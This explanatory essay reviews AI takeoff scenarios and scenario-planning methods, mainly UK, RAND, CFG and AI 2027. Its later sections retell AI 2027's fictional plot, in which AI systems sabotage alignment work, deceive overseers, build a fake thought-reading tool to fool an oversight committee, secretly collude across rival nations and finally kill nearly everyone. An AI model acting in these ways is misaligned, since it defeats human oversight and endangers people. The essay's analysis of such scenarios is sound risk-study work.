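# Scenarios of an early AI takeoff under weak international coordination, and how to test them

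## What do these scenarios describe, and how does a scenario differ from a forecast?

Scenarios of an early AI takeoff are written accounts of how the next few years could go if AI systems begin to do the work of AI researchers. They differ in their dates and endings but start from much the same situation. Some time before about 2030, a leading firm has AI systems that write its research code, run its experiments and suggest what to try next. Those systems help build successors that are better at research, so the next round goes faster. A handful of firms in the United States and China own such systems. No law or treaty restrains these firms, and each expects that a rival would go ahead if it stopped.

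### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's original definition, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, also used the agricultural revolution as a comparison. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American think tank RAND, that modellers often replace this definition with one that is easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

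Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, use the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues use a slightly lower standard, which covers most economically valuable work. Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound nearly alike. Forecasts by most methods have moved earlier since then.

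Some of that gap comes from treating three events as one. First a capability exists, probably inside the firm that built it. Then people use it widely. Then productivity, jobs or the balance of power change measurably. In American factories, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work before 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Takeoff scenarios depend mostly on the first event. AI research can speed up inside one company before anybody else has bought the product, so slow adoption in the wider economy is a weaker objection to these scenarios than it first appears, though it is a good objection to their claims about jobs and growth.

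Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff is "early" here if it begins before about 2030, even if it lasts a decade. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the firms that build them.

Coordination is weak when rival firms and states have no binding, verified and enforced agreement to limit AI development. They may still talk and make voluntary pledges. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments each announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The quoted wording doesn't cap what either country may build or let either inspect the other. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,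 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Coordination in this case is weak rather than absent because a hotline could still matter a great deal in a crisis.

### Scenarios, forecasts and exercises

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how events could unfold. It does not need a probability, and many scenario writers decline to give one. A forecast is a claim about the future that includes a date or a probability and that events can prove right or wrong.

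Bengio and colleagues report both scenarios and forecasts of how fast AI will improve in the next few years. In the four scenarios, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it accelerates, the AI systems of 2030 match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own. The OECD's analysts call all four scenarios plausible and don't assign them probabilities. The forecasts come from a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from specialists in AI forecasting was 20 per cent. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave a figure of 8 per cent, which rose to 18 per cent if AI systems could beat human researchers at projects lasting a month.

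Unlike the four scenarios, that last number shows which development would change the forecasters' minds. But even a clear forecast is hard to grade on its own. If the burst of progress happens, that won't refute the people who gave it an 8 per cent chance, since such events happen about one time in twelve. It takes many forecasts to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. The OECD's four scenarios are even harder to test, because together they cover nearly everything from stagnation to machines that outperform people, so almost any outcome in 2030 will resemble one of them.

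A scenario is useful for exposing a chain of events to criticism. An author who writes out who does what, and in what order, has to explain where the computer chips came from and why the government did not step in, and readers can then challenge the least plausible step. But a scenario cannot show that its chain of events is likely. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true in full, even though it also makes the story easier to picture.

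In practice, a scenario can contain forecasts. *AI 2027*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is written as a narrative scenario, but it includes dated claims that anyone can check when those dates arrive.

A tabletop exercise is a structured game in which people play governments, firms and others through an unfolding crisis. The organisers write the opening and the players supply the rest, so the result is evidence about what people ask for, whom they trust and what they forget. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises on the arrival of AGI that RAND researchers ran in 2024, the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. Such an exercise is not evidence that the crisis itself would occur, because the organisers chose it. The evidence about people is also limited, because players lose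 little if they misjudge a rival in a game.

### Where scenario planning comes from

The scenario method grew out of nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND during the early Cold War, studied what a nuclear war would do to a country and how more of its people could survive one. He published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. Kahn had no past nuclear exchanges from which to calculate odds, but he could describe how such a war might start and proceed, and ask what a government would by then wish it had prepared.

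Pierre Wack brought Kahn's ideas into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Shell's planners had sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to a session paper of Salzburg Global. At about that time, the company brought in Wack, who had run planning at its French arm, to get the executives to pay attention. Shell's planners had to some extent envisioned the two oil shocks that followed within the decade. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that planning by forecast had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s the errors became more frequent and occasionally enormous. If he was right, forecasts were least reliable in unstable periods, when companies most needed them. Shell's experience is the best advertisement for scenario planning, but rather weak evidence that it works. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and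 extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, complained of a lack of empirical research into Wack's contribution, and according to an article in Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning in Shell's style had never really been about prediction.

Planners use scenarios when they cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are, as is the case with advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues describe people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, who reach very different conclusions. They also cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured argument. People would usually settle such a dispute by checking whose past forecasts were right, but few forecasts about AGI can be checked yet.

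Defence planners face the same difficulty. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. They also argue that forecasts are of limited practical help, because a minister who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening has learned very little about whether any particular measure would change that figure.

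This reasoning can go too far. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates risk from uncertainty, and holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty. That is a sensible reason to think about several futures at once, but an incomplete guide to spending. A government that prepares for five futures must decide how much money and staff to put into each, and the split implies a set of odds even if nobody writes them down. Even a poor forecast makes those odds explicit, so people can argue with them.

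### Who writes them, and for whom

Independent forecasters write scenarios for the public and for people in the AI field, often hoping that readers will argue back. Think tanks write them for officials. Sarma and colleagues address their advice on using forecasts mainly to American executive agencies, Congress and the national security community. Governments write scenarios for their own use. The British ones, for example, are meant to let departments test their policies against a common set of futures.

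A scenario's intended use affects what goes into it. The British officials deliberately left out any response by their own government, since a department cannot test a policy against a future that already contains it. The omission is therefore not evidence that the British government will fail to act. Independence is also a concern, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of their own review's prose, under human direction and with human checks on the facts and citations. They saw no systematic bias from this, but allow that the models may share blind spots.

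### Three claims in one story

Every scenario of this kind joins three separate claims:

- Takeoff is fast. Once AI systems do most of AI research, progress that would have taken years takes months.
- Control is concentrated. A few firms in two states hold the systems that matter, and nobody else catches up in time.
- Institutions fail to respond. Firms, governments and international bodies do not slow the work, check it or share control of it soon enough.

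Each of these claims can be true without the others, though readers of a good narrative tend to accept or reject them together. Takeoff could be fast and control dispersed if the key methods leaked or if the best systems were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Control could stay concentrated for decades without a takeoff, much as two companies have long dominated the market for large airliners. Institutions can also fail at slow problems with many participants, as the history of climate negotiations suggests, while governments that had agreed on limits and inspections beforehand might cope with a fast takeoff.

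The British scenario writers use separate scales for capability, distribution of the technology and global cooperation. In one of their scenarios, progress slows and many countries compete at the frontier, but cooperation is still poor. The experts they consulted found this combination coherent. That does not make it likely, but it suggests that poor cooperation does not depend on explosive progress.

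Each claim also needs a different kind of evidence. How fast takeoff would be depends on how much AI helps with AI research and on what else slows that research, such as experiments that take a long time to run. Concentration depends on who has the chips, the money and the best models, and on how far behind the others are. Evidence for the third claim comes from what firms and governments have done when they received a warning. A company's announcement that AI now writes its software is evidence about speed, but it doesn't show whether a competitor can do the same or whether a regulator will act.

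The claims influence one another. A six-month lead could be decisive when progress is fast but matters little when it is slow, so fast progress favours concentration. It also leaves a parliament less time to pass a law. The influence runs the other way as well, since firms that face no common limit have a reason to hurry. These links affect how probable the whole scenario is. If, for illustration, each claim has a one in two chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight if they are independent and one in two if they are always true or false together. If they only tend to be true together, the chance is somewhere between those figures. Two people who agree on the probability of each claim can therefore still differ by a factor of four on the probability of the scenario.

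## How are the scenarios built?

Scenario writers have to pick a few futures out of an enormous number. Some list the possibilities and remove those that make no sense. Others sort them on a simple grid, or start from the present and write forward a few months at a time. The choice of method matters to readers because a future can be missing from a set for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

### Listing every combination

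Morphological analysis means listing all combinations of outcomes on several axes and removing those that contradict themselves. The Government Office for Science used it in 2023, together with workshops, to build its first set of AI scenarios for 2030. More than 70 experts contributed. The officials began with five critical uncertainties (factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows): capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

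Five axes with two ends each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and threw out implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

The June 2026 update has six critical uncertainties because the officials separated how widely people use AI from what happens to their jobs. They also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

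| Critical uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts at nearly everything cognitive |
| Distribution and model access | A few firms and countries monopolise the frontier | Many firms and countries compete there, and open-weight models keep up |
| Security | AI systems often evade control; misuse is severe and widespread | AI systems act as intended; misuse is rarer and milder |
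| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI replaces large numbers of workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over military AI brings fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but nations agree on shared governance standards |

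A future that scores 1 on adoption and 5 on labour displacement, for example, contradicts itself, because firms that use AI for a limited range of tasks and give it little autonomy cannot replace large numbers of workers with it. Counting only the extreme scores, six axes give 64 combinations. Striking out this pair removes 2^4 = 16 of them, since the other four axes can vary, and leaves 48. If the team also rejects a score of 1 on capability together with a score of 5 on labour displacement, 40 remain. That pair also occurs in 16 combinations, but eight of them include low adoption and have already been removed.

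The original grid had 32 combinations, and each rejected pair could remove at most eight. The team removed 19, so if it did so only by rejecting pairs, it must have rejected at least three. Checking pairs saved no effort at that size, because five axes with two ends each have 40 pairs. But six axes with five scores each have 15,625 combinations and only 375 pairs, which a group of experts can debate in a few days.

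The second rejection is more doubtful than the first. The officials chose their scores relative to the present, so even a 1 on capability means AI substantially more capable than today's, which might be enough to put many people out of work. They also acknowledge that their scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, although restricted access, law or culture could hold adoption back. When a team rejects futures because they violate an assumption its members share, the remaining futures will all fit that assumption.

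The limits of the axes also exclude some futures before anyone checks any pairs. Even the best score on global cooperation describes nations that share standards but still compete and militarise AI. The scale does not include a binding agreement to limit development, with verification and enforcement. Coordination is therefore weak, in the sense used here, in all 15,625 combinations. That may be a fair reading of what is possible by 2030, but it is an assumption of the British work, not a finding.

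### Crossing two dimensions

A grid with two dimensions is much easier to take in than one with more. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) builds eight scenarios by crossing two levels of centralisation in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes: the United States gains power, its competitors gain power, the geopolitical order shifts in some more basic way, or AGI development halts.

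RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter summary, gives examples. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development.

One dimension of this grid is a possible cause (how centralised development is) and the other is the outcome. An author who fills it in starts with each outcome and works out what could lead to it. This is useful for defence planners because they can't skip the outcomes they dislike. But the grid doesn't show whether centralising development makes an American advantage more likely, which is probably the first thing a policymaker would ask. It pairs every outcome with both levels of centralisation, so the answer depends entirely on how probable each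 cell is. The author also chooses everything else within each cell, including the speed of takeoff.

### A blended method

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wanted more dimensions than such a grid can hold. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers combined morphological analysis with year-by-year storytelling and expert review. They started with 25 parameters that could change a major policy decision and cut them to nine, removing those too far up or down the chain of causes. For example, they dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

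The researchers turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For automated AI research, the answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. For an international safety agreement, the answer is yes only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, adopt a binding framework that restricts development. CFG's method therefore allows for the strong coordination that the British scale leaves out.

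Nine such questions have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers ruled out many sets at once by rejecting pairs and triplets of answers. For example, they rejected an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because they thought AI would probably not become such an urgent national security issue without the very rapid gains that automated research would bring. Rejecting this pair removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

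This is a contestable judgement about politics. Each government could spend tens of billions of dollars on AI because it fears what the other might achieve, and the technology could then disappoint both. That would be a costly race with poor cooperation and no takeoff. CFG excluded this possibility, so its scenarios allow an all-out race only when progress is fast, and they are not evidence that the two go together. The British set includes a milder version, in which progress slows and cooperation is still poor.

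CFG's researchers also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they considered such worlds unlikely. Someone who knew open-weight models only from these scenarios could easily conclude that releasing them always leads to disaster.

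The researchers grouped what was left into about ten stories, drafted each one year by year and asked 20 experts for comments. They borrowed from the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its views in several rounds, and excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. In the first drafts, the arms race led to acute conflict. Some feedback pointed instead to a long, tense standoff in which states act more cautiously, so the researchers wrote both. The finished set, CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five main scenarios with two endings each.

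CFG also put numbers on its scenarios. The computing power used in the largest training run grows at a base rate of 2.5 times a year in the scenario where AI hits technical limits, and 3.5 times a year in the takeoff scenario. The researchers drew on outside projections but say they chose the figures to match the narratives. The figures help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence that any of them is more likely.

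### Writing one path

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending, rather than working from a list of combinations. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story.

The authors first wrote the "race" ending by asking what seemed most plausible. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they went back to a late point in the story and asked what would most likely leave people in control from there. That second branch became the "slowdown" ending. Including both endings therefore doesn't mean that the authors considered them equally likely.

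Writing forwards forces an author to specify details that a scenario describing only the world in 2030 would not need. In early 2026, for example, the story's fictional leading company makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without AI, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The scenario's term for this is an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, and it includes the time experiments take to run. The company's American rivals are three to nine months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI.

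The early part of the story is better supported than the later part. Up to 2026, the authors largely extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research and changes those trends, and the authors warn that their uncertainty grows substantially. During 2027, the story's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all people at all tasks. That pace is roughly the authors' median guess, but they think the change could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly.

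So much detail makes a scenario less likely to be right than readers may expect. If an author faces ten forks and has a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each, the chance of getting the whole path right is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. An author who picks the most likely step at each fork will probably also produce a smoother path than real history, because a surprise is rarely the most likely next step.

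The title *AI 2027* also caused some confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a probability of 15 per cent and every other year less, 2027 is the mode even if most of the probability lies in the 2030s. A narrative with one timeline has to pick one year, so it doesn't show the long tail of later dates.

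### Did the models produce the story?

*AI 2027* came with research supplements on timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, the goals of AI systems and security. Someone close to the project said in an online discussion that the models in these supplements had not generated the plot, though a reader could reasonably suppose that they had. He compared the timelines model to a rough calculation that an author does to check that an idea isn't crazy, and he saw most of the supplements as essays explaining the intuitions behind the story. He would rather have critics argue against the story itself. Another participant replied that most people they had talked to about *AI 2027* outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear this, and that the authors should be explicit about it.

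Kokotajlo rejected the claim that the supplements had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. After comparing memories with Lifland, he said the team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, going back and forth between them. He conceded that calling the timelines model a sanity check was somewhat accurate, but thought it undersold the work.

By his account, some supplements influenced the story much more than others. The estimates of computing power went directly into it. Early work on AI goals determined which goals the AI systems in the story ultimately have. The security research mostly confirmed what the team already had in mind. The takeoff model helped the authors choose milestones and the research speed at each, though neither man could clearly remember how much it had changed the pace of events.

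The team first chose 2027 as the date because it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he based on general arguments and a very crude version of the later timelines model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the story by a year but decided against it because a rewrite would have taken a lot of time and not changed the implications much. Kokotajlo said that they would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

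If this recollection is right, the effect of an error depends on which supplement contains it. The story uses the estimates of computing power, so an error in them is also an error in the story. An error in the timelines model matters less because the date depended little on that model, but for the same reason the model gives the date little support. The model was also an easy check for the date to pass, since few models with such uncertain inputs can rule out a particular year. CFG avoided this argument by stating that its numbers describe its narratives.

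### What the methods are good for

Listing combinations is the best way to find futures that none of the participants would have thought of, within the limits of the chosen axes. But the scenarios it produces are fairly general. The British set is also as hard to refute as the OECD's, because the officials expect the real future to include elements of all five scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another. Departments can still test policies against such a set, but it cannot become more credible by turning out right.

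*AI 2027* covers far less, since its two endings share most of one path. It accepted this because its stated goal was predictive accuracy. It made concrete claims, asked others to state their disagreements publicly and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that people could later judge who had been right. CFG is somewhere in between. Its thresholds and yearly steps let readers see which scenario events resemble, but it gives no probabilities, so if events resemble none of the scenarios, readers can't tell how wrong it was.

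The British work left likelihoods out of its scope. CFG considered assigning them but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. Readers may still infer likelihoods by counting scenarios, but a takeoff is not 20 per cent likely just because it is one of the five British scenarios. The proportions in the set come from editorial decisions. The experts who chose the original five wanted variety, and in 2026 the officials added a prosperity scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

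The projects are also not independent, so if both sets of scenarios contain a takeoff driven by automated AI research, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts. CFG took early cues for its parameters from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and used the *AI 2027* projections of computing power as an upper bound for its own.

### Leaving the government out

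The British scenarios leave out any response by the British government, which makes institutions look more passive than they would probably be. In "Transformation Economy", one of the five, AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030 while most of the profits go abroad. A real government would probably tax, subsidise, retrain or restrict something well before then, wisely or not, because unemployed people vote. In the scenario, pressure mounts and the government does nothing. The distortion grows each year, since a measure taken in 2027 would have changed conditions in 2028.

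Other governments in the scenarios are free to act. They increasingly use trade controls in "Slow Burn", and allies agree on safety standards in "Augmented Growth". Britain can therefore look unusually passive merely because of the rules of the exercise. The officials warn that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm without government intervention, but people quoting the warning can easily leave out that condition.

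In CFG's futures with fast progress, governments may regulate strictly, form military partnerships with AI companies, or move so slowly that the companies gain leverage over them. If progress is slow, CFG expects national or regional rules but no nationalisation, because officials would not feel enough urgency. In *AI 2027*, the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with the leading company after a leak. When a government does too little in these stories, that is a claim about how officials behave, and readers can compare it with what officials have done.

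## What happens in the scenarios when coordination is weak?

The plot of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depends on decisions by a few dozen people. The fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and, in mid-2026, about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company.

### From coding assistant to automated laboratory

In late 2025, OpenBrain decides to focus on AI that speeds up AI research, hoping to stay ahead of China and its American competitors. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 gives it a progress multiplier of 1.5. Anyone who stole the model's weights (its trained parameters) would get most of that advantage, and OpenBrain's security can withstand only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. The company is working on defences against top criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it is far from being able to stop a foreign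 state.

In mid-2026, China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, commits the country to AI. Chinese firms are short of chips, so the state pools what they have. Over the next year it merges the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent and builds a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Over 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips go to this zone. Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so they decide to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 now.

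By January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that the model might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, though the tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. In February, it presents the model to American officials, one of whom raises the idea of nationalising the company. The President holds off and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's credentials to copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. America retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into the zone and cut the zone off from outside networks.

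OpenBrain's research then accelerates. In March it builds Agent-3, which writes code better and faster than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the multiplier only to 4, because extra programming brings diminishing returns when other parts of research are the bottleneck. By June, the multiplier is 10, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast as usual, since roughly half of it normally comes from adding computing power, which still grows at the old rate. In August, the multiplier is 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent. In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and a multiplier of 50, or about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

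DeepCent is by now two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's research multiplier rose from 10 to 25 in the two months before August 2027, so its lead equals roughly 20 to 50 months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace. That is why officials in both capitals treat the gap as a matter of national survival.

Hardly anyone outside OpenBrain and the White House knows how far the company's AI has advanced. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government sees nothing. In July, the trailing American firms push for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the President already supports the company. In August, China makes overtures about an arms control treaty, which also fail. American officials study what such a treaty might look like, but they also draw up plans to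 seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and to bomb data centres in China.

### The vote

In September 2027, OpenBrain's monitoring finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, it performs better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover when the task gives no reason for them.

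*AI 2027* attributes this to how Agent-4 is trained. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow area where people can check the answers, training rewards claims that look honest as much as claims that are honest. Agent-4 ends up with a drive to do research and gain influence, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Others reply that the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and that a pause could let China take the lead. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 internally. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

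The committee gets to vote only because Agent-4 is caught. *AI 2027* says in a note that it is very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, since it is already somewhat better than people at the relevant work. Events would then roughly follow the race ending, without anyone having chosen it.

### If the committee continues

OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. After OpenBrain puts it to work in November 2027, Agent-5 manipulates what the committee sees. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly labels Agent-5's own thoughts harmless.

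In "AI 2027", China is three months behind the United States by December 2027. Its leader, frightened by the case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. "AI 2027" describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

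In 2028, each country's AI persuades its armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AI systems direct the construction of factories, and the factories produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the two countries make peace and agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves the AI systems that designed it. In mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

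Under the 2029 treaty, international monitors watch the United States replace its chips, and the new chips do run Consensus-1. But nobody can check Consensus-1's goals, so inspectors who count chips and confirm which program runs on them would not have prevented this ending.

### If the committee slows down

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, so they have to communicate in English that people can read. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, about five times the expertise it had before. The researchers question isolated copies about Agent-4's past work and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but speeds up research by a factor of barely 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

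To protect the US lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The companies' leaders could have fought this in court, but they cooperate in return for a place in the project. The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, who can all read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI so that no member can secretly use it against the others.

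No such arrangement exists between the two countries. DeepCent has caught up by December 2027, and China wants a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They agree on none of these, because neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technology for detecting cheating.

In January 2028, OpenBrain produces Safer-2, which actually has the intended goals. By February, its successor has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's model. OpenBrain's model tells the President he can hold back, race hard or make a deal, and he chooses to race. By April, OpenBrain has a superintelligent system, Safer-4. The race ending reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so the slowdown delays it by about four months.

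In July 2028, the AI systems again make a deal. DeepCent's latest model, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, and the two design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain. The White House receives a full account, while Beijing gets a cover story about a fair peace treaty. War is averted and poverty disappears, but a very small group of people controls the AI systems.

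People survive in the slowdown ending, which is often read as the good one, even though their governments never learn to coordinate. They survive because OpenBrain solves alignment in about three months and has five times China's computing power, and because the AI of its rival, DeepCent, is willing to bargain. If the alignment work had taken a year, DeepCent would have been far ahead by the time OpenBrain finished. The authors say that they do not recommend the slowdown or endorse many of the choices in either branch.

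### Decisions that would have changed the ending

The scenario branches at the vote, but several earlier decisions had already made slowing down seem harder to justify. If OpenBrain had protected Agent-2 against a state attack before February 2027, DeepCent would have had to rely on its own weaker models. DeepCent would then probably have been much more than two months behind in October, which would have weakened the main argument for continuing, that "China is right behind us."

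Another fork is technical. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in long strings of numbers, which carry more information than words but which people can't read. *AI 2027* calls it possible that the first systems to automate AI research will still reason in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and *AI 2027* says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the slowdown ending, the company reverses this choice in October and loses its lead by doing so. Choosing readable reasoning in March would have set the company back less and given it several more months to read what its models were thinking.

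American leaders could also have pursued China's overture in August, when neither country yet had a system that was actively scheming against its makers. By November, in the race ending, a treaty would have had to survive Agent-5's influence on the committee. It might still have worked if the first step had been to switch off the chips. Even in December, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down.

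In both endings, the party that is behind asks for a halt. The trailing American firms want regulation in July, and China wants a treaty in August and again in November or December. OpenBrain and the White House always have a lead to protect or recover. If that pattern is realistic, the leading party will rarely want to accept an offer to stop unless it fears its own systems more than its rival.

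The story also depends on one company being well ahead of its American rivals. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong competitors only one month behind it. One company's committee could not slow such a race, because the other two companies would reach the same point within weeks, so the President would have to restrain all three at once. Closing down the trailing companies would also be harder, since a firm one month behind has much less reason to accept a merger than a firm nine months behind.

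### The British and RAND versions

The Government Office for Science covers the same case in "Take-Off", the most extreme of its five scenarios. By 2030, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Developers give safety less priority because they are racing, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Growth is substantial, but many people lose their jobs. The scenario scores poorly on security, global cooperation and how widely the frontier is shared.

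"Transformation Economy", in the same set, also scores poorly on cooperation and on sharing the frontier, but it scores well on security. AI progress continues at roughly its present rate, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks but does not surpass the experts. The British officials therefore find it coherent that states could fail to cooperate and still have AI that mostly behaves as intended, at least if progress is slower. In this scenario, countries such as Britain lose money and jobs because coordination is weak.

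The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* fits "The New '90s" quite well. This is the one of RAND's four scenarios with centralised development in which the United States gains power, and in the slowdown ending most American computing power goes to one project and China gets the worse of the bargaining. The race ending is nearly as centralised, but it fits the outcome in which the geopolitical order changes more fundamentally, because neither country ends up in charge. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on whether the central project controls its own AI.

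### Concentration without a takeoff

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in full. In "Takeoff", the scenario closest to *AI 2027*, self-improving AI systems drive rapid progress. "Arms Race" centres on competition between the American and Chinese governments and ends in either acute conflict or a long standoff.

"Big AI" challenges the standard story more, because power becomes concentrated in a few firms even though AI never takes over research. By late 2025, AI agents speed up progress at the leading American companies by 50 per cent. *AI 2027* has almost the same figure for early 2026, though it counts only algorithmic progress. The stories then diverge, because in "Big AI" the agents still cannot do original scientific research and need people to supervise them. The companies turn to products and user data. A 50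 per cent speed-up measured at a real company would therefore fit both stories. Evidence that AI could choose good research directions by itself would do more to distinguish them.

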